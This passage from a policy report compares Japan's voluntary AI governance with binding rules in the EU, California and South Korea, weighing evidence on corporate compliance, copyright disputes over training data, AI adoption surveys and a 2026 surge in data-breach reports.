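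The case for the voluntary text is stronger on publication. The G7 asked for a public report on every significant release, whereas signatories of the EU code publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. The public may therefore learn less about a model under the EU code than the G7 wanted, even though EU officials may learn far more than Japanese officials can. A researcher who prefers public scrutiny to supervision could reasonably favour California's rules on this point, because developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments on their websites.

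### Did the EU draw on the Hiroshima code?

The wording of the AI Act suggests that its drafters used the Hiroshima list of risks. Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, refers to risks that "international approaches" had so far identified as needing attention. The risks it lists closely match those in the Hiroshima code and appear in nearly the same order. They include models that copy themselves or train other models, and an event whose effects could spread to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". That last phrase is identical in both texts and too unusual to be a coincidence.

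The timing fits as well. The G7 published its code on 30 October 2023, while the EU was still finalising the AI Act, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted that day. EU negotiators reached their political agreement that December. They knew the code well, since the EU had taken part in the G7 talks and the European Commission published the text itself (*Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023).

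The list had some influence on the code of practice through recital 110. The code's drafters chose four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They said they based this choice partly on the recital and on "international approaches", but they did not name Hiroshima.

However, Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the Hiroshima code as building on policies that G7 members already had, so it would be wrong to call this an export of Japanese policy. One of the code's main sources was American. The developer Inflection AI wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the commitments companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Those commitments covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models. They did not include the chain reaction across a city, but European officials helped negotiate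 the Hiroshima text and may have contributed that phrase themselves.

The computing threshold, deadlines and fines in EU law, which Japan lacks, did not come from the G7, which had none to copy. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it wanted incident reports to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible. This does not reflect Hiroshima's influence, because the framework comes from the OECD's work on recording AI incidents, which is separate from the questionnaire for the Hiroshima code. On this evidence, Hiroshima helped to spread a shared list of dangers, and each government then decided how strictly to make developers deal with them.

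### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a company with yearly worldwide sales of €20 billion trains a new model with 3×10²⁵ operations and wants to sell it everywhere.

In the EU, the model is at three times the 10²⁵ threshold, so the law presumes it carries systemic risk. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but it must notify the Commission either way. If it signed the code, it must also finalise its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release, have outsiders test the model unless an exception applies, and send its report to the AI Office.

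The model's training used 30% of the 10²⁶ operations that California's SB 53 sets as its threshold, so the law places no duties on the company for this model, however dangerous it proves to be. But the law also counts later training toward the total. If the company uses more than another 7×10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the model will pass the threshold and the duties will apply.

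South Korea's safety duties would not apply either, since its threshold is also 10²⁶. In Japan, the company decides for itself whether the model counts as advanced under the Hiroshima code, and the working group has not chosen a threshold for the planned law.

The fines differ even more than the thresholds. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or that doesn't properly supply requested information, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

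| | Largest possible fine for this company | Share of yearly sales |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% × €20 billion = €600 million | 3% |
| California, if the model crosses 10²⁶ | $1 million per violation | About 0.005% |
| Japan, under present AI law | 0 | 0% |

The €15 million alternative in EU law would not matter here. It exceeds 3% of turnover only for companies with sales below €500 million.

These fines are maximums that a regulator may never impose, but they affect whether a careless company has a financial reason to comply. If skipping some tests saved this company €5 million, even a 1% chance of the full EU fine would cost it more on average (€6 million). In California, it would still save money even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine for one violation. According to the legislature's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million. With that maximum, a company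 that expected to be caught would have expected to lose money by skipping the tests. The California law must therefore rely more on publicity, and on companies' wish to obey the law, than its use of "shall" would suggest. In that respect it is closer to Japan's system than to the EU's.

### Can Japan rely on other countries' laws?

Foreign laws may give Japan some protection even without a Japanese statute. Large developers usually train one model and sell it in many countries, so they have little reason to guard its weights less carefully for Japanese customers than for European ones. If a developer tests a model for its ability to help make biological weapons before selling it in Europe, people in Japan benefit too.

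Foreign governments and researchers expect such effects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter of the EU code may indicate the norms that will shape what the world expects of leading developers. California's governor argued that the state could shape AI policy "beyond our borders", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In a small Japanese example, NTT borrowed from the EU's AI Act for its own risk definitions.

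If this argument is right, Japan can attract developers with light rules while the EU pays for inspections. The argument is probably right about security and about tests that a developer needs to run only once, but it is much weaker for the other commitments in the table.

The biggest gap is in Japan's access to information. Under the EU code, developers send full reports to the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state may share them with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. Japanese officials can read what a developer publishes, but they may not learn about an incident until the EU, California or the developer decides to tell them. Some businesses have already declined to answer Japan's inquiries under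 Article 16, whereas the AI Office's requests in August carried the threat of a fine.

Safeguards can also differ by market. A model's weights are the same everywhere, but a company can vary its filters, its checks on who may use the model, and the release date by country. A filter that works well in English or French may miss the same dangerous request in Japanese, and neither the EU nor California has much reason to test for that. If the European Commission restricted a model's access to the EU market, the developer could still sell it in Japan and might even try harder to do so.

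The binding laws also leave some developers uncovered. A developer that sells nothing in the EU has no duties under the AI Act, and one that trains its models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations has none under California's law. A Japanese company that serves only Japanese customers could fall outside both laws, as could a foreign developer that chose Japan because its rules were lighter.

Japan also has no vote on these laws, so relying on them means accepting whatever changes foreign regulators make. The EU has already postponed parts of the AI Act, California cut its maximum fine before SB 53 passed, and a US federal law could override the state's rules altogether.

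Anthropic's proposal that one evaluation and one report should count in every country would give Japan the evidence that developers already prepare for the EU. This would add little to developers' costs and be cheaper than duplicating the paperwork. It would work only if Japan had a legal right to receive the documents and staff who could check that the tests covered Japanese users. The reporting duties in the 2026 amendment plan could provide that legal right, although the outline does not include regular risk reports.

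## Do companies comply without penalties?

Companies have mostly done what Japan and the G7 asked when it required little of them or when a government contract depended on it. There is much less evidence that voluntary rules have stopped companies from doing something they wanted to do. The Japanese government reports that some businesses would not cooperate with its inquiries. Most of the evidence is about companies' paperwork, because outsiders can rarely watch them train and test models.

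### Guidance that suppliers treat as an order

Some Japanese guidance seems to work almost like law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. It covers places, including Japan, India, Brazil, Britain and the EU, that have some influence over AI but host no developer of the most powerful models. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for general-purpose AI rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and divided them into 382 provisions, usually one for each relevant section. AI models proposed many of the classifications, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

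Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those. Japan had 25 provisions in five documents, none of them binding, but it was one of five jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area. In these counts, a vague provision has the same weight as a strict one. The counts also exclude general laws that apply to AI without targeting it, such as most privacy law, so the zero for Japan does not mean that companies there have no legal duties.

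One of the five Japanese documents is the 2026 version of the government's procurement guideline for generative AI. It creates no duty that a court could enforce, but Schwab and colleagues classed the wording of its provisions as mandatory. Its check sheets require suppliers' systems to be tested before release and again after any major update to the model.

Schwab and her colleagues rely on a single anonymous Japanese expert to explain why such a document might bind anyone. The expert said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and gave the example of screening telecoms suppliers on national security grounds. The government issued guidance that did not name its target, and the industry understood whom it meant. One interview cannot establish how companies across a country behave. The researchers also acknowledge that they recorded what documents require and did not observe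 whether anyone complies.

The examples also fit a simpler explanation. Companies may obey because the ministry has something they want, whatever they think of guidance in general. Telecoms operators need radio licences from the government, and a software supplier that fails a procurement check loses a sale. The researchers describe something similar in the United Arab Emirates, where a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. If this explanation is right, guidance will have little influence on a foreign developer that sells little to the Japanese state.

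A case from Chile is harder to explain this way. The national consumer agency recommended that businesses disclose their use of AI, and industry resisted at first. Chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, according to a Chilean expert the researchers interviewed. This is better evidence than the Japanese example because customers can see the change. However, adding a label costs a shop almost nothing, so the case says little about whether companies would adopt more expensive safety measures without penalties.

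Outsiders can't run a similar check on the AI Guidelines for Business, because companies keep their completed checklists to themselves.

### Who has filed a Hiroshima report

When the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code opened in February 2025, 13 developers had voluntarily committed to completing its questionnaire. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists 12 of them among the first 19 organisations to report: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and all seven Japanese companies that had committed (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). Amazon had also committed but was not on the list. Meta, the French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI had not committed and were not listed either.

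That is a good record, but companies that commit early to a voluntary scheme are the most likely to follow through. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the seventeen organisations that had sat on a task force advising on the framework's design submitted reports. These organisations already knew about the framework, so lack of awareness can't explain why most of them didn't report.

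By late November 2025, the total had reached 24 organisations. Nine were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, with one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral were among the organisations that promised in May 2026 to use the redesigned questionnaire. Updates matter more than first reports because they can show whether a company carried out its plans, such as NTT's plan for a transparency report. The main studies of the framework cover only the first round, so none compares companies' updates with their first reports.

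### What the reports reveal about practice

Three groups have studied the first round.

| Study | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | The first 20 reports | Covers only organisations that chose to report |
| University of Tokyo | Interviews with 11 participants, mostly Japanese but including four American firms, and a consultation meeting | Covers only organisations that chose to report |
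| Bogen and colleagues | 24 reports, 110 survey responses and some interviews | Respondents were mostly people already interested in AI policy |

Bogen and her colleagues deliberately included organisations that knew about the framework but hadn't reported. They also disclose that several of them work at the Brookings Institution, which receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that one has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Their findings are fairly critical of large developers, so there is no obvious sign that these ties influenced the results.

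Some of the findings concern whether companies follow particular actions in the code. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks or cryptographic signatures, and few had adopted them. Companies with consumer products often published reports on their models, while those selling to other businesses mainly disclosed information in contracts, which the public cannot read. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary by OECD staff, described openness about training data as inconsistent.

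The companies' accounts of other actions are more encouraging. The companies described testing by people who try to break the system, restricted environments for risky experiments, and plans for handling incidents. Those developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, which goes beyond the code.

These descriptions come from the companies, and readers have few ways to check them. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned or piloted ones. The organisations described tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. About a third linked extensively to other websites, sometimes instead of answering. Some of the best-known model developers relied on policies they had already published and were vague about how those policies worked in practice. The researchers suspect that companies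 under the most scrutiny may choose to give less detail, even though they could give the most.

The reports are also hard to compare because they differ in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused on its models. TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, marked several sections as not applicable, saying it did not deploy advanced AI. The reports from NTT and Google do not show whether NTT tests its models more thoroughly than Google does.

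Even a detailed and accurate report does not show that the code changed what a company does. Anthropic, for example, adopted its policy of tying safeguards to capability thresholds in September 2023, a month before the G7 published the code. A report that describes a practice older than the code shows only that the two are compatible.

The best evidence of an effect is that several participants told the OECD that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, and a company has no strong reason to invent it. But better coordination does not necessarily make a model safer, and none of the three studies measured whether it did.

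Companies also objected when the University of Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports, the idea that would have put the most pressure on them. Participants told the OECD that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. The concern about honesty is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness would score worse than one that hides it. Participants also wanted public recognition, such as an official logo, but a logo that every participant receives rewards a company for filing a report and gives it no further reason to improve its safety work.

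### Inquiries under Article 16

The clearest evidence of non-compliance in Japan comes from the government working group reviewing the AI Promotion Act. Its outline of 18 November 2026 mentioned businesses that had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞.

The working group gave no names or numbers. Two refusals out of three requests would be a serious failure, while two out of 200 would be a good result for a voluntary system. Officials were also arguing for stronger powers at the time, so they had more reason to mention refusals than to count the companies that helped. The statement shows that not every company treats a request from the Japanese government as an order, but it doesn't show how common refusal is.

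In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok, xAI's chatbot, the Japanese government began looking into the matter and asked X, the social network that offers Grok, to improve its safeguards. This is an obvious candidate for one of the inquiries that met with a refusal, but the working group did not say whether it was. Until the government publishes more, it would be unfair to assume that X refused.

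Two American states, Oregon and Virginia, took a different route and announced lawsuits in November 2026 against SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to ITmedia NEWS's *SpaceXをオレゴン州とバージニア州が提訴 Grokの性的画像生成で* (2026). The states accuse the company of ignoring safety in features such as a "Spicy" mode and of deceiving consumers. They say Grok produced sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. On its safety account, X says it has strengthened its protections.

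A court can order a company to hand over documents, which Japanese officials cannot do under Article 16. But if the states are right, the company also ignored binding law. The lawsuits came most of a year after the images first caused an outcry. Penalties make it harder to refuse an investigation, but they don't guarantee that a company will behave well before one begins.

The number of answers officials receive from companies is also a poor measure of product safety. A company might stay silent because its lawyers fear that an answer could be used against it in another country, but fix the problem anyway without officials learning of it. Another might answer every question politely and change nothing, which may reassure officials too easily.

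### Article 30-4 and the dispute over Sora 2

Copyright is a useful test of voluntary compliance because developers and rights holders want opposite things. Japanese law favours developers. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which parliament added in 2018, lets anyone use a work without permission as long as the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Copying works so that a computer can learn statistical patterns from them normally doesn't count as enjoyment, even when a company does it for profit.

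The article has two main limits. A developer cannot rely on it if the developer also intends to reproduce the works' creative elements, for example by training a model on one artist's drawings so that it will produce copies of them. The article also does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. The Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

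Article 30-4 covers training, and ordinary copyright law applies to what the model produces. An image infringes copyright if it is similar to an existing work and derives from it. A rights holder may find derivation hard to prove without knowing what the developer used for training. In its 2024 guidance, the agency took the view that one would normally presume derivation if the model had trained on the work. Information about training data can therefore decide a case even when the training was legal.

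These rules were tested when OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025. Users soon made clips with characters that looked like ones from famous Japanese cartoons and games. OpenAI had at first expected rights holders to opt out if they objected. On 3 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would get more control over their characters, under a system closer to opt-in.

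A week later, the Japanese government publicly asked OpenAI not to do anything that could infringe copyright. On 27 October, CODA, a trade body whose members include Studio Ghibli, asked the company to stop training on its members' works without permission. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, so a developer cannot avoid liability by responding to objections afterwards. This argument is strong for videos that copy a character but more doubtful for training, where Article 30-4 often removes the need for permission.

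OpenAI changed a practice without being fined in Japan, but Altman announced the change before the Japanese government made its request. American film studios, which could sue for large sums at home, were also objecting at the time. Fear of litigation under binding law explains the timing better than respect for Japanese guidance does. The announcement concerned what users could generate, and OpenAI did not promise to stop training on Japanese works.

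### The 2026 principles on training data

The government then adopted another voluntary code on 25 August 2026. It sets out principles on intellectual property and transparency for companies, including foreign ones, that offer generative AI to the public in Japan. Companies that accept the code must either follow each principle or explain publicly why not, as under Japan's existing code for institutional investors. The government began taking notifications from companies on 26 October (春夏冬, 2026, *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*).

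The code has three principles:

1. The company publishes an overview of its models, the kinds of data it trained them on, the programs it uses to collect data from the web, and its measures to protect intellectual property. These measures include respecting paywalls and avoiding pirate sites.
2. If a rights holder is in a legal dispute or preparing for one, the company answers whether specific web addresses were in its training data.
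3. If a user notices that something the AI generated resembles another person's work, the company answers the same question for the user.

According to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, companies do not have to reveal trade secrets or sensitive security information because the government did not want to make them too cautious.

Five companies notified the government on the first day: Google, SB Intuitions, ABEJA, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were not among them. One day is too short to judge uptake, especially since officials warned that new names could take time to appear on the list.

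Google published the overview and pointed out that website owners can use a Google setting to keep their content out of training. It declined to follow the other two principles, saying that a model does not store its training data or the addresses the data came from, that no reliable system exists for telling outsiders whether a given address was used, and that disclosure could expose trade secrets or security information.

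ABEJA, a Japanese company, also declined both. It said it did not have the web addresses its training data came from. SoftBank's SB Intuitions agreed to answer both kinds of question as far as its records reasonably allow. It published a policy for handling requests and set up a form for them.

Google's first reason is true but mostly irrelevant, because a rights holder is asking about the company's records, not the model's contents. The second reason is stronger, given how much data Google collects, but the code covers that situation. A company with no system for answering is supposed to say when it will have one, and Google gave no date. Google might reply that the obstacle is technical and that it can't honestly give a date. The government does not review the explanations, so nobody is responsible for deciding who is right.

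ABEJA's answer points to a flaw in the design. A company that keeps no list of its sources has a good excuse for not disclosing them, while one that keeps careful records has to do the work of answering. For the second and third principles to have an effect, the government will probably have to ask companies to keep these records first.

The method may also suit investors better than artists. When an investor gives a poor explanation under the older code, its clients can move their money elsewhere. A manga artist who dislikes Google's explanation can keep new work out of future training, but can't withdraw old work from an existing model. The AI code also discourages readers from criticising a company merely for leaving something undisclosed.

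The minister responsible for digital policy, Toshiharu Furukawa, has promised to monitor the notifications and update the code where necessary. So far, the code has led to some new disclosure, and at least one company has set up a procedure that it probably would not have created otherwise. Rights holders have yet to show whether the procedure gives them useful answers.

### Japanese and foreign companies

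The Hiroshima reports give only weak support to the claim, often made by supporters of soft law, that Japanese companies follow guidance more faithfully than foreign ones. All seven Japanese developers that promised a report in February 2025 delivered one, compared with five of the six American ones, and Japan supplied more reports than any other country. But a single American company accounts for the difference in delivery rates, which is far too little to establish a national trait.

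Japanese companies also had less to lose by reporting. Three of the seven are telecoms operators, and NEC and Fujitsu are mainly IT companies. Bogen and her colleagues found that such firms, in any country, tended to report thoroughly on committees, security procedures and legal review but said little about the particular dangers of advanced AI, understandably, since most of them do not build the most capable models. Japan's high participation therefore adds little information about the risks that worry the government most.

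Training data is more burdensome to disclose, and a company's nationality did not reliably predict whether it would answer questions about it. SB Intuitions, a Japanese company, agreed to answer, but another Japanese company gave the same refusal as Google. SB Intuitions may have found it easier to agree because it develops its own models and has kept at least some records. A company's type of business seems to matter at least as much as its nationality.

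The Article 16 refusals could have settled the question, but the government has not said whether the businesses that refused were Japanese or foreign. If several were Japanese, the argument that domestic companies treat guidance as an order would be seriously weakened. If all were foreign, the argument would still stand, but it would not apply to the foreign companies that supply much of Japan's most capable AI.

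### How companies kept other voluntary promises

Companies' voluntary commitments to the US government show a similar gap between promises and actions. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on these commitments, many of which overlap with the Hiroshima code. They used only information the companies had made public. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies received zero.

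A company with a zero may have protected its weights well without saying so. The Hiroshima reports have the reverse problem, because companies described safeguards that readers couldn't check. In both cases, outsiders end up measuring what companies are willing to disclose.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise, which is easier to judge. Sixteen agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more signed up later. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies that had published such a policy. That is a majority, and several of them might never have written one without the deadline, but a sizeable minority missed a simple and very public target without any formal consequence.

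Timing is another weak point. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a description of its safety tests until some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. The G7's Hiroshima code sets no deadline for release reports, so it would be even harder to tell whether Google had broken the code.

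A voluntary scheme can also fail because the most important companies don't join. Canada has a voluntary code for generative AI, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and her colleagues that it has little influence because major developers of the most advanced models have not signed it. The Hiroshima code does better in this respect, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported under it.

Of the promises companies have made, outside testing would probably reveal the most about whether they keep the others. Several leading developers let independent groups test their models before release, though no law in the countries that Schwab and colleagues studied requires this. But the evaluators say that their access is inconsistent and that they get days to test, well short of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for only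 a few months, so it is too early to tell whether the prospect of fines will get evaluators more time.

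## Has light regulation brought more AI use or more harm?

AI use in Japan has grown fast since 2024, and reports of hacking have risen sharply since the summer of 2026. The available figures don't show that light regulation caused either change. They do allow a rough check on the AI Policy Study Group's aim, set in its 2025 interim report, of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI while still dealing with the risks. Japan's AI use has caught up a good deal but still trails that of the countries it compares itself with.

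### How many people use AI

The most useful comparison comes from the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, because for three years the ministry has asked people in four countries whether they have ever used a generative AI service.

| People aged 20 and over who had used generative AI | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 74.4% |
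| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 93.1% |

The ministry's headline figure for Japan in fiscal 2025 is 58.8%, higher than the table's, because that year it also surveyed 15- to 19-year-olds, who use AI far more than older people. The table excludes them. For the other three countries, the 2025 figures are averages of the ministry's results for the five older age groups, which were equal in size.

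Japan's gap with the United States widened from 37 points in the first survey to 42 in the second, then fell to 22 in the third. The gaps with Germany and China also widened and then narrowed. The Cabinet's statement in the second AI Basic Plan that Japan had fallen further behind by 2025 therefore fits the second survey better than the third.

The survey's levels of AI use are less reliable than the trend. The ministry questioned 1,236 people in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries in January and February 2026, all from online panels, according to its notes on method. People who sign up to answer surveys online probably use AI more than other people do. The ministry found that 91.7% of 15- to 19-year-olds in Japan had used generative AI. A few months earlier, the Children and Families Agency had found only 46.2% among high-school students who use the internet, according to Jiji Press'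 *46 Pct of Japanese High School Students Use Generative AI* (2026). The age groups differ far too little to explain a result twice as high.

Another official survey, by the government's Consumer Commission, came closer to the ministry's figure, finding that 55% of people aged ten and over used AI in early 2026, according to *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026). Of the users surveyed, 57% thought AI had made their lives better and 1.5% thought it had made them worse. This is some evidence of benefit, but a survey of users would miss people who gave up AI after a bad experience.

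The ministry did not survey South Korea, but Microsoft estimates AI use there and elsewhere. It scales up anonymised activity on its own platforms to the population aged 15 to 64, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Digital Today reported that, by this measure, 37.1% of working-age South Koreans used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up 6.4 points in three months, the steepest rise in the world. The American figure was 31.3%, less than half the Japanese ministry's figure for the United States, partly because Microsoft counts people who used AI during the quarter, while the ministry counts anyone who has ever tried it.

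South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains in AI use in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). South Korea's binding AI law took effect that January. Its gain is evidence against the idea that passing such a law quickly frightens people away from AI, but it does not show that binding rules are harmless, because the government had promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

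### Companies use AI widely but not deeply

Japanese companies have narrowed the gap even more. The white paper's chapter on companies reports that the share using generative AI for at least one task rose from 55.2% to 86.4% in a year. The American share barely moved, from 90.6% to 90.9%, while Germany reached 91.6% and China 98.1%. Two years earlier, the ministry had found shares of 46.8% in Japan and 84.7% in the United States, according to Jiji Press' *生成AI、企業の47%利用 欧米と開き* (2024).

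These figures probably overstate AI use in all four countries. The ministry surveyed only managers at companies that had at least ten employees and had already begun to digitalise. It also excluded anyone who didn't know their company's policy on AI.

A company also counts as a user if its staff only use AI to write up meetings, which is the most common use in Japan. The gap between Japan and the other countries is larger on the ministry's other questions. In Japan, 27.0% of companies had no organised effort to change their work with AI, compared with 1.4% in the United States, 4.9% in Germany and 2.6% in China. Small and medium-sized Japanese companies were much further behind than large ones.

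Japanese companies also report fewer safety checks. Only 26.1% have experts review an AI product or service before launch, compared with 38.1% of German companies, 52.5% of American ones and 59.0% of Chinese ones. Soft law alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the United States has no general federal AI statute either and its companies report reviews at twice the rate. The ministry suggests that companies in the other three countries have more to check because they more often put AI into what they sell to customers.

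### Investment, offices and domestic models

The case for light regulation is weakest on private investment. The government conceded in the second AI Basic Plan that Japan's gap in private AI investment had widened by 2025, after nearly a decade of relying on guidance. Investors may care about rules, but they also look for researchers, large markets and start-ups that can grow, and the United States leads in all three.

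Foreign investment in Japan is weak evidence that light regulation attracts AI companies. In April 2024 OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo, its first in Asia, and Microsoft announced $2.9 billion of spending on data centres and related projects in the country. Supporters of soft law can cite both, but OpenAI also announced an office in Paris that October, two months after the EU's AI Act entered into force. Companies open sales offices where they have customers, and data centres depend more on land, electricity and fast connections than on a permissive AI law.

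Japanese developers such as NTT and SB Intuitions build their own models, but the effect of regulation on this work is hard to separate from that of public money. By the time of the interim report, the government was already supplying developers with Japanese-language data, supporting AI chips and data centres, and funding young researchers. It also rewards useful applications. In March 2026 the air-conditioning company Daikin and a partner won the top award in a state-run competition. In their system, repair engineers wear cameras and an AI agent checks the footage for missed steps. Daikin expects to have fewer veteran engineers, so it had a reason to build the system under almost any AI law.

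### The surge in hacking reports

The most alarming figures come from the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, which counts companies' reports of personal data breaches caused by unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
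| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

Companies filed 2,094 breach reports in six and a half months, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate in early October was more than nine times that of April. The breaches exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population, which means many people must appear more than once.

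Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI, which is good at finding weaknesses in systems. That is plausible, but the commission's table has no column for attacks that used AI. Hackers also still get in through well-known holes. MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the commission was advising companies whose poor safeguards had let attackers in through flaws in VPNs, the software that staff use to connect from outside the office. An attacker might find such a flaw with AI, with an ordinary scanning tool or in a published list.

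The number of reports also overstates the number of attacks, because when a contractor holding a company's data is hacked, both may report the same event. On 13 November, an attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of them filed a report, that single attack would produce more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October. The October figures are also preliminary and exclude reports from finance, telecoms and government bodies, which are filed elsewhere.

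Even so, double counting is unlikely to explain the whole surge. MM Research Institute, a private firm that counts cases separately, found that breaches at business cloud services stayed below ten a month until the summer, then reached 52 in November.

### Why the surge is not a verdict on soft law

The hacked companies were already bound by Japan's privacy law, which requires them to protect personal data and to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it. Parliament made that law stricter in July 2026, adding surcharges, though most of the changes may take up to two years to come into force (渡邉, 2026, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*). If the October figures are evidence against any Japanese law, they are evidence against the privacy law at least as much as against the AI Promotion Act.

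*Puluhan Juta Data Pelanggan Bocor di Jepang, AI Disorot* (Jumali, 2026) reports that South Korea suffered a wave of attacks in the same weeks, although it already had a binding AI law. Some of the causes are specific to Japan but have little to do with AI policy. Foreign hackers used to struggle with Japanese, and AI has removed that barrier, according to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports that security experts also blame slow decisions inside Japanese organisations for letting the damage spread, and that some people suspect the hackers used AI developed in China. A Japanese law on AI services could do little about a model that an attacker abroad has downloaded.

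A binding rule might help against attackers who use a commercial chatbot, because the provider could block them. The present Act does not require providers to do this, as critics of soft law correctly note. To know how much difference a rule would make, officials would need to find out which tools the attackers used.

The choice of statistic matters too. Total reported breaches of personal data, including misaddressed letters and lost files, fell from 21,007 in fiscal 2024 to 19,417 in fiscal 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*. The AI Promotion Act took effect during fiscal 2025. A supporter of the Act could cite this fall and a critic could cite October 2026, but both would be assuming that the Act changed how often hackers succeed, even though it requires almost nothing of hacked companies.

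### Deepfakes and fraud

Harm from deepfakes and fraud is harder to count. The study group's interim report cited prosecutions but did not estimate how common such crimes were. Prosecutors brought these cases under ordinary offences such as defamation and fraud, so totals for those offences mix AI cases with others. Many victims will never know whether AI was used. For example, someone who sends money after a phone call from a supposed relative may not know whether a person or a program produced the voice.

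Public databases of AI incidents are a poor basis for ranking countries by how much harm their laws prevent, because they rely heavily on news reports. A fake image of an American celebrity can lead to hundreds of articles in English, while a fake image of a Japanese pupil may lead to none if the school deals with it quietly. A low count for Japan could mean that the country is safe, that its newspapers cover such cases less, or that the people who maintain the database do not read Japanese. Counts also rise when journalists become interested in a subject. The databases are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur.

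The sexualised images that users made with Grok in early 2026 caused an outcry in Japan and lawsuits in two American states. This case is also hard to use as evidence of the law's effect. The product was much the same in both countries, so a difference in the number of images would reflect differences between users more than differences in the law.

### What the figures can and cannot separate

Crediting light rules with Japan's rise in AI use requires knowing how many people would have used AI under a stricter law, which nobody can observe. The usual substitute is to compare Japan with a country that chose stricter rules, using changes over time rather than levels so that lasting differences between the two countries cancel out.

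Comparing growth in AI use between countries can be a misleading way to judge regulation, as the ministry's surveys show. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, use rose by 25.5 points in Japan and 11.9 points in Germany, which is under the EU's AI Act. In the previous year, it had risen by 17.6 points in Japan and 24.6 in Germany. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act between the fiscal 2024 and 2025 surveys, and a supporter might credit it for Japan's larger rise that year. But Japan relied on guidance in both years, so light rules alone don't explain why it gained on Germany in one year and lost ground in the other.

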